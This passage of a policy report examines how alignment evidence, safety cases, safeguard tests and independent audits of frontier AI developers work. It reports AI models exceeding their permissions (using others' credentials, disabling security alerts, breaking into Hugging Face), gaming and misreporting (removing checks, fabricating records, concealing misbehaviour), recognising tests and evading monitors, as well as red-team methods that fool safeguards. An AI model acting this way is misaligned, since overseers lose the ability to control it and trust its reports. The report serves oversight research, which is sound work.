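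Evaluators also can't be certain of a model's motives from its behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed that Astra consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capability tasks. In a November post for Redwood Research, Pan called this concerning but thought ambitious goals were unlikely to be the reason.

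Automated auditing agents are AI systems that search for faults that fixed tests miss. An agent changes a model's tasks and surroundings, observes the response, and uses it to plan the next attempt. OpenAI's auditing agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such a search can show that a fault exists and under what conditions it appears, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the agent looks for conditions that bring it out. OpenAI therefore turns some findings into fixed tests to compare models.

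Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can provide evidence that the model's written reasoning does not. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Interpretability tools have also helped auditors find an objective that Anthropic had planted in a model. But researchers lose some information when they translate internal activity into a human concept such as a goal. An active representation of concealment gives them a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

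Reviewers can inspect a model's training tasks, graders and logs to find out what the developer rewarded. If an automated grader gives full marks to a solution obtained by cheating, training may teach the model to cheat. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next. A review of training can reveal incentives to misbehave before the behaviour appears in a test, but it cannot show exactly what the model learned from them. An Apollo study published in July 2026 found that reinforcement learning of the kind companies use increased reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward.

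Records of real incidents show how models behave in the conditions that tests try to imitate. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic gave its model a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, yet the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored use afterwards. A day is a short time to examine a model that may work on one task for many hours. Incident records can reveal faults that nobody designed a test for, but a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that a model is aligned if monitoring is poor or few people have used the model.

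Anthropic argues in *Putting up Bumpers* that half a dozen methods, none reliable on its own, could together detect any dangerous misalignment in models at about the level of human experts. If six methods each missed a dangerous fault half the time, independently of one another, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases. But the misses may not be independent, because a model that recognises tests could both pass the behavioural scenarios and evade the auditing agents. Interpretability, training reviews and incident records therefore add more than another set of scenarios would.

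### Safeguards as a parallel requirement

For misuse, the developer has to show that safeguards work against people trying to defeat them. Red-teamers test the safeguards by disguising their requests, asking the model to act out a role, or rephrasing a question until it answers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 about the weaknesses of current tests. Single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, where a user can begin with harmless questions and gradually change the subject.

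Refusal rates also don't account for repeated attempts. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 independent rephrasings has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Regulators would learn more from how much time and skill the best red-teamers needed to get a harmful request answered, and whether the developer would have noticed and stopped them.

This evidence is easier to get than evidence of alignment, because testers can hire people with the skills of likely attackers and give them the same access as an ordinary customer. Testers have no comparable way to obtain a sample of the misaligned models that future training might produce.

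Developers also have to test safeguards against the model itself. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When it replayed some of the internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Replaying sessions is a fair test for known faults, but it can't measure how well the monitor would handle new ones. Business Standard reports that OpenAI has since also tested its monitors against simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them.

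### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that a developer tests a model 3,000 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%. That may sound low, but a popular model has a great many uses.

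| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | About 1 |

The trial results are consistent with any true number of failures from zero up to the bound. A rate of 0.1% might be tolerable for minor failures, such as a misleading progress report, but it would not be for an attempt to disable a power grid. Nobody is likely to run and check three million realistic trials to test for such an attempt.

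Safeguards reduce the number of trials needed. In the earlier example, the regulator would accept one harmful success in a million uses. With alignment tests alone, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials to support that claim. If safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, the developer would need only about 30,000 clean trials, plus about 300 attempts against the safeguards without a failure to support the 99% figure. Since each bound has 95% confidence, the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence. This is a strong reason to require both alignment tests and safeguard tests where the harm is severe.

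The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand versions of one office scenario would provide little evidence about how the model behaves in a laboratory or a bank. An agent can also run for days in a single use and have thousands of chances to misbehave, so a ten-minute test is not equivalent to one use.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the bound will be too optimistic. Apollo Research and OpenAI encountered this problem in 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tested models for covert misbehaviour and tried a training method that reduced it significantly without eliminating it. The results were harder to interpret because the models increasingly recognised the tests. In one run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

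The effect on the bound depends on how often the model recognises the tests. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of them, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only *n*(1 − *r*) of the *n* trials provide any evidence. If *r* is 20.6%, 3,000 clean trials count as 2,382, and the upper bound rises only from 0.10% to 0.13%. If *r* is 99%, they count as 30, and the bound is 9.5%. The model could recognise tests for particular dangers more often, because a scene in which it has a convenient chance to sabotage its developer may look more artificial than routine office work.

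Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. UK AISI reported in 2026 that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real deployment data when asked to, but this doesn't show how often the models do so unprompted. In May 2026, Apollo observed a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

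Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is for partly explains the difference. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the failure rates were inaccurate.

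OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. The model being tested may notice inconsistencies in the simulated responses, and newer models may detect a simulation that earlier ones did not.

### Why fewer faults can be a worse sign

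METR found overt faults in GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had detected such behaviour and disclosed incidents to METR, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this detection and disclosure somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

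Many faults count against a developer and few faults might too, so a developer could reasonably complain that its position is impossible. Other evidence can help explain a clean result. If the developer has removed the cause of a fault, reviews of training, interpretability and incident records should all improve along with the test scores. If the model has only learned what testers look for, this other evidence may not improve, or may conflict with the scores.

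Pan's argument about assessments implies that a clean result should reassure people only if the tests would probably have caught a misaligned model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, based on what is known about its training, and that every aligned model passes. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. If they catch only 30%, a pass reduces it to only about 7%. Taylor and colleagues' blue team initially classified only one of five models correctly, so skilled testers cannot assume that their detection rate is high.

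Anthropic's essay proposes measuring how well alignment evaluations detect misalignment by having researchers who know all the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests need improvement. Failing to build such a model is weaker evidence that the tests work, because a model can be misaligned in many ways and the researchers will have tried only a few.

The essay also warns that using the same tests repeatedly can make them less reliable. Each time a company retrains a model that failed, it risks selecting for one that evades the tests. A long series of failures is also evidence that the training process usually produces misaligned models. If 95% of attempts produced a misaligned model, and the tests caught 90% of those, about two-thirds of the models that passed would still be misaligned. A developer should therefore disclose how many versions failed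 before one passed, and what it changed between them.

### From evidence to a safety case

The developer brings this evidence together in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The stated use matters because evidence that Heron is safe as a customer-service assistant does not show that it is safe with administrator access to a bank's systems. Anthropic has sketched several safety cases and argues that each should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It expects that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

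On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which people and AI agents would review the training data, and graders would penalise cheating. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. Companies would track evaluation awareness and set levels at which it blocks further work. They would also attack their own sandboxes to test them, keep records that no one can alter,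 and run live monitors that can pause training automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

The guidelines also call for staff to write down how a run might go wrong, and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted a model's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about alignment as well as about the safeguard.

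In November, OpenAI said it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access in deployment, sandboxes can do less, so the safety case depends more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

One safety case can be divided into claims that outsiders are able to examine separately. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo has agreed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

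- Training did not give them an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- They have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If they did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

The claims about tests and internal use rest partly on the claim about detectable reasoning, because a clean record in tests or internal use would prove much less if a model could plan subversion without leaving any trace. Current evidence only partly supports the claim that such planning is detectable. Mythos Preview's internal activity sometimes indicated concealment when its written reasoning did not, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

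Anthropic (2026) also relied explicitly on an inability argument in its April risk report on Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model did not have dangerous coherent goals, and that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for that conclusion. So alignment evidence does not fully replace inability arguments once a model crosses a threshold. The claim that the model cannot deceive its testers still needs its own capability tests, safety margin and expiry date.

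A company can also state a conclusion more confidently than its evidence allows. In its safety reports, Google DeepMind called two Gemini 4 models "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued on Redwood Research's blog in November that the reports did not demonstrate a low risk of losing control. A regulator that requires safety cases therefore needs someone qualified to reject bad ones.

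### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment evidence has begun to influence what companies train and release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold in August 2026 and that the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra in September but did not release the next version.

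OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, on 28 September after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, went beyond the tasks it had permission for, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways and was less inclined to give up on hard tasks.

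The decision shows that alignment tests can detect worsening behaviour in a model early enough to stop its release, even when the company has a commercial reason to release it. The faults were visible, though, and a model that deceived its testers more skilfully might have passed. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company has less commercial reason to hold back a model whose faults its customers would never notice.

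OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The new fault may well have been milder, but Jain's public remarks in September did not give a numerical threshold for release. A regulator could check whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times only if the company stated in advance which tests count, what failure rate blocks a release, and who may approve an exception.

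## What an independent audit checks

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from the developer, which usually wants to release the model. The proposal's fifth premise is that outsiders can check that evidence. They need skill, access and independence to do so. How much of each they need depends on what they are checking, and people use "audit" for several different jobs.

### Kinds of outside scrutiny

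In outside testing, an evaluator runs its own tests on a model and reports the scores, without needing to know what the developer has claimed. If a university gives Heron, the invented model, a new set of hacking puzzles, the result is evidence about Heron but not about whether the company tested it properly. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary customer's access at the end of 2025.

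Red-teaming is a search for failures. A red team changes its approach as it learns and combines small weaknesses into a serious one, as hired hackers do when they test a company's network. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and who disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a model that has to reason in writing would find doing the same much harder. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* announced a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which staff from METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities.

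Verifying a claim is narrower. The company states that it ran the password test on the final version of Heron, and the verifier checks whether it did. A company that chooses which claims to submit can pass with claims that are true but unimportant.

An audit against a standard compares what a company does with a requirement from a law, industry practice or the company's own safety policy. The standard must be specific enough that a company could fail it. When a policy leaves a decision to "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's does, an auditor can confirm that the right people made the decision but has no agreed measure for showing that it was wrong.

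Certification summarizes an audit's result in a form people can rely on without reading the audit, such as a safety mark on a kettle. It suits products that stay the same after the test. But a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or filters any day, so Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

### From the test log to the decision

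An auditor of a capability claim can start by checking that the company ran the tests it reported. The auditor can use the logs to see which version of the model the company tested, how many attempts it allowed, and whether it left out any unfavourable results. Heron's auditor found the outdated password test this way. The auditor also has to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and can do so by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs.

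Repeating the tests is more work, and the results need careful interpretation because they vary by chance. Heron broke into the simulated network in 14 of 40 attempts, or 35%. If it succeeded in 20 of 40 when the auditor repeated the test, the rate would be 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, even if both tests were conducted honestly. The auditor therefore has to decide before repeating the test what size of gap would be suspicious.

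Auditors can rarely repeat every test. Suppose that a company misreports five of its 50 tests and the auditor repeats ten at random. The auditor has about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the five. If the company misreports only one test, the chance falls to 20%, even if the whole safety case depends on that test. It therefore makes sense to repeat every test that the conclusion rests on and to sample the others.

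The auditor next asks whether elicitation was strong enough. The most convincing check is to try to get better performance from the model than the company's testers did. An easier one is to ask the company. Before METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also used an automated review of the model's reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance, which gave it evidence beyond the company's answers.

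Even sound tests may not support the conclusion the company draws from them. The auditor therefore has to check the argument in the safety case for missing steps and ask what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. This requires knowledge of the danger as well as of testing, because an evaluation expert who doesn't know biology may not notice that a biology test leaves out the hardest part of making a virus.

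Finally, the auditor can check whether the company acted on the result. Release checklists, records of decisions and interviews with staff show whether a failed test delayed anything, and whether the promised safeguards were switched on and stayed on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's risk report. An auditor who read only the description of the safeguards would also have missed the gap.

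### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an audit by how many of these things the auditor has checked directly rather than taken on trust.

| Level | Scope | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | The company's statements are mostly true | Weeks to a few months |
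| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; decision records; interviews across several teams | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least |
| AAL-3, high | All of the company's activities | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years |
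| AAL-4, very high | All activities, including any that the company tries to hide | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Nobody has found a completely new way around the checks | Continuous |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that it spent three weeks testing a model and found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could state that the company had not carried out any undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which the parties do not trust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues borrowed its standard from arms control.

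The two lower levels can detect mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to detect fraud. This is a serious limitation for regulation, because regulators most need to catch the companies with the most to hide. An AAL-1 audit relies so heavily on the company's own statements that some other professions would not call it an audit. It still adds to the company's self-assessment, because the auditor can run private tests and question the company's reasoning.

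In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first examples. METR drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts of that earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very unsure of both dates.

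They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For the proposal in this report, AAL-2 seems to be the lowest adequate level for a model above a threshold, because an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and so cannot tell a regulator whether the required evidence is genuine.

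### Why the audit covers the company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor of Heron might examine the public version while the company's researchers use a more capable one without safeguards. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Heron might refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out in pieces when working as part of a larger system. Or the product might be very secure while the model's files sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run Heron without any safeguards.

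To avoid these errors, the auditor would examine three parts of the company together: its models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for how it used its chips may have trained or run something the auditor does not know about. The auditor also has to understand who makes decisions, who writes the documents and what pressures they are under, to judge how far to trust everything else.

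Apollo Research had proposed a similar division earlier. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, traced the effects of an AI system back through its behaviour and abilities to the decisions behind it, and identified five kinds of audit:

- **System evaluations** examine what a model can do and tends to do.
- **Security audits** cover theft of the model, and a model's attempts to copy itself out of the company.
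- **Deployment audits** take place before each wider release.
- **Training design audits** examine plans for training before and during the work.
- **Governance audits** look at the institutions and rules under which people make these decisions.

They included evaluations because standards were still emerging, so a strict compliance audit would often have had nothing to measure a company against. They also emphasised what they called affordances, the opportunities a model has to affect the world, such as internet access. Connecting a model to a new tool can make it more dangerous without changing the model, so they wanted an audit before any such change in affordances. Brundage and colleagues' proposal adds hardware as a separate subject and a grade for how much an audit proves.

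One objection to auditing whole companies is that a team with three weeks may learn more by examining a single model. Brundage and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow an audit to concentrate on one area. The auditor would then have to state what it had assumed about the rest of the company, so that nobody could mistake a good report on Heron for a good report on its maker.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

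METR's 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report shows what an auditor can do when the company's evidence is thin. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. AI research was the field Anthropic understood best, and it treated progress there as an early sign of what a model could do in other sciences.

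Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, and its own measurements of Claude models. METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published the review on 8 May.

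With this material, METR could compare the survey with Anthropic's summary of it. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely", the lowest option on the form. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question about the threshold. The accurate result was therefore that 15 participants thought the model unlikely to meet it, some of them after a follow-up conversation, and one gave no direct answer.

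The survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscount. "Unlikely" meant any chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%. Only the second group's opinion would support a claim of very low risk. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that it was part of ruling out a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, which could have skewed the result in one direction, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, because it had found in its own experiments that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

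METR found gaps in the rest of the argument too. Anthropic had not shown that automation would reach AI research before it reached dangerous work in biology or hacking. It had also considered only full automation. If models did all the experiments and engineering while humans only chose the direction, AI could still advance much faster, and the dangers Anthropic was worried about could follow.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and Anthropic told it about the missing answer. It lacked the expertise to investigate the comparison with biology and hacking, and did not review the report's separate sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also did not clearly describe how long each participant had used the model, so METR could not tell how well informed the participants' opinions were.

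METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It rated several problems as significant but none as critical, its term for a flaw severe enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed if the original report had been its only evidence. But since the model's release, METR had published its own evaluations, and months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field.

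A regulator deciding whether to allow a release could not rely on evidence from months of public use. That evidence existed here only because Anthropic had already released the model, and if the model had been dangerous, the harm would have occurred during those months. According to METR, Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but the company did not have adequate grounds for it when it decided to release the model. An auditor with the power to delay the release would have had to ask for more evidence. Based on some of METR's recommendations, this could include a larger survey with neutral wording and a "very unlikely" option, and records of how efficiently the company's methods use computing power and how much it spends on research.

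METR wrote a second version of its review that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but it advises readers to use the original. This is sensible because if an auditor published only its opinion of the corrected document, outsiders would not learn that the first one contained a mistake, or how reliable the company's reports are before an audit.

### The Frontier Risk Report

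Anthropic had written its own case, and METR commented on it. In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR instead chose the question. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure METR used with four AI companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also told METR what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential details METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report covering all four.

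METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. For means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. For motive, it collected incidents in which agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions or deceived people. These came from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and METR's tests. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of what models tend to do, or to misbehaviour in staged scenarios. For opportunity, it examined the companies' monitoring and drew on the red-teaming exercise at Anthropic.

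METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

The pilot was broader than an AAL-1 audit, because METR examined how the companies used and monitored their models as well as the models themselves, but it verified less than AAL-2 requires. One important piece of evidence was the companies' statement that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and nothing in METR's account suggests that it could inspect the training to confirm this. If a company was wrong, monitoring the reasoning was less reliable than METR supposed.

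### When to audit

In January 2025, METR argued that powerful AI models, unlike products such as cars and toys, can cause harm before their release. Someone can steal a model, staff can misuse it, and a misaligned model can do damage while the company is training it or using it internally. An inspection just before release makes sense for a car or a toy, which cannot hurt the public while it is still in the factory. It would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026.

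The stages also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. A company can end the danger from public or internal use by stopping that use, but a poorly secured model can be stolen for as long as the company keeps the files. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and avoid building one that they could not yet secure. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use. METR still regarded testing before release as necessary, because the public can misuse a model in ways that a company's staff would not.

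Models inside a company can also be well ahead of those that outsiders can test. If time horizons double every four months, a two-month lead makes the best internal model's time horizon about 40% longer than the best public model's. An auditor who sees only released models would be two months behind and could miss a change in the rate of progress.

A later METR study at Anthropic suggests that this happened in 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the increase. The estimate's interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times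 the earlier rate, and METR's researchers disagreed on some points. The data on internal models made it much harder to argue that, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos Preview, progress had not sped up. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still have argued this.

The finding also bears on METR's objection in May that AI could speed up research well before it automated the whole job. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that she thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An auditor who visited once a year could have missed the whole change, since a model time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

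Examining everything continuously would be wasteful, so Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing to how fast each thing changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated tools would continuously monitor a model's settings and behaviour and alert the auditor when either moved outside the range the audit had covered.

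The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. They would establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, which requires permission to run the models involved and analyse the training data. A company has an obvious reason to describe an incident as an isolated fault, and only someone who can examine the training can contradict it.

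An assessment during a training run could find the causes of an incident before it happens. The auditor would read the training plan beforehand, check what access the model will have during training, and examine a sample of what the graders reward. In its current proposals, METR also wants to know whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, which nobody can determine by testing the finished model alone.

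This work needs someone on site. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training and speak with staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A regulator could use such evaluators to decide whether a training run may continue, and keep a separate check before release for dangers that arise from how customers use the model. That check could be shorter because the auditor would already know how the company made the model.

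## What auditors may see and what they may publish

Evaluators inside a company can check only what it lets them see, and the public learns of a problem only if the evaluators may report it. The fifth premise depends on both access and the freedom to publish. A company that opened every log could still hide a bad finding if it controlled publication, and one that allowed free publication would run little risk of a bad finding if outsiders could see only its public chatbot.

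### Which claims each kind of access can test

| Access | Claim it lets an auditor check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product refuses certain requests or reaches a stated score | Whether the model refused or a filter around it did |
| A version without refusals | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the model is holding back |
| Reasoning traces, the model's unedited written reasoning | The model did not plan in writing to cheat, and did not remark that it was in a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
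| Weights, the numbers that make up the model | Fine-tuning does not bring out further ability, and internal activity shows no sign of concealment | What the company rewarded in training |
| Training data and grading rules | Training did not reward misbehaviour or include the test questions | What the model learned from them |
| Incident logs | The model has not misbehaved in internal use | What the monitoring missed |
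| Staff interviews | The company followed its own procedures, and its report leaves out no serious internal doubts | Whether staff feel free to speak |

Suppose the company claims that Heron, the invented model, has never used someone else's password during internal work. An auditor with access only to the public interface can test whether Heron would do so in a constructed scenario, but cannot check whether it already has during internal work. The incident logs could show that the claim is false. An interview might reveal a gap in the logs, for instance that one team switched off logging for a week to save money.

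For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. This access let METR try to measure what the model could do. METR did not list weights or training data among what it received. It wrote that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether models are merely learning to evade the company's monitoring, because settling that question requires deep access to internal systems.

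Some checks also need equipment that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company estimated what criminals could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish, by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI thought few outsiders could run such an experiment, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. They pointed out gaps and the company improved the procedure, but no outsider repeated the experiment to confirm the result.

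### The argument against relying on queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) examines what auditors lose when they have only "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model queries and read its outputs. "White-box" access adds the model's weights and internal activity, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

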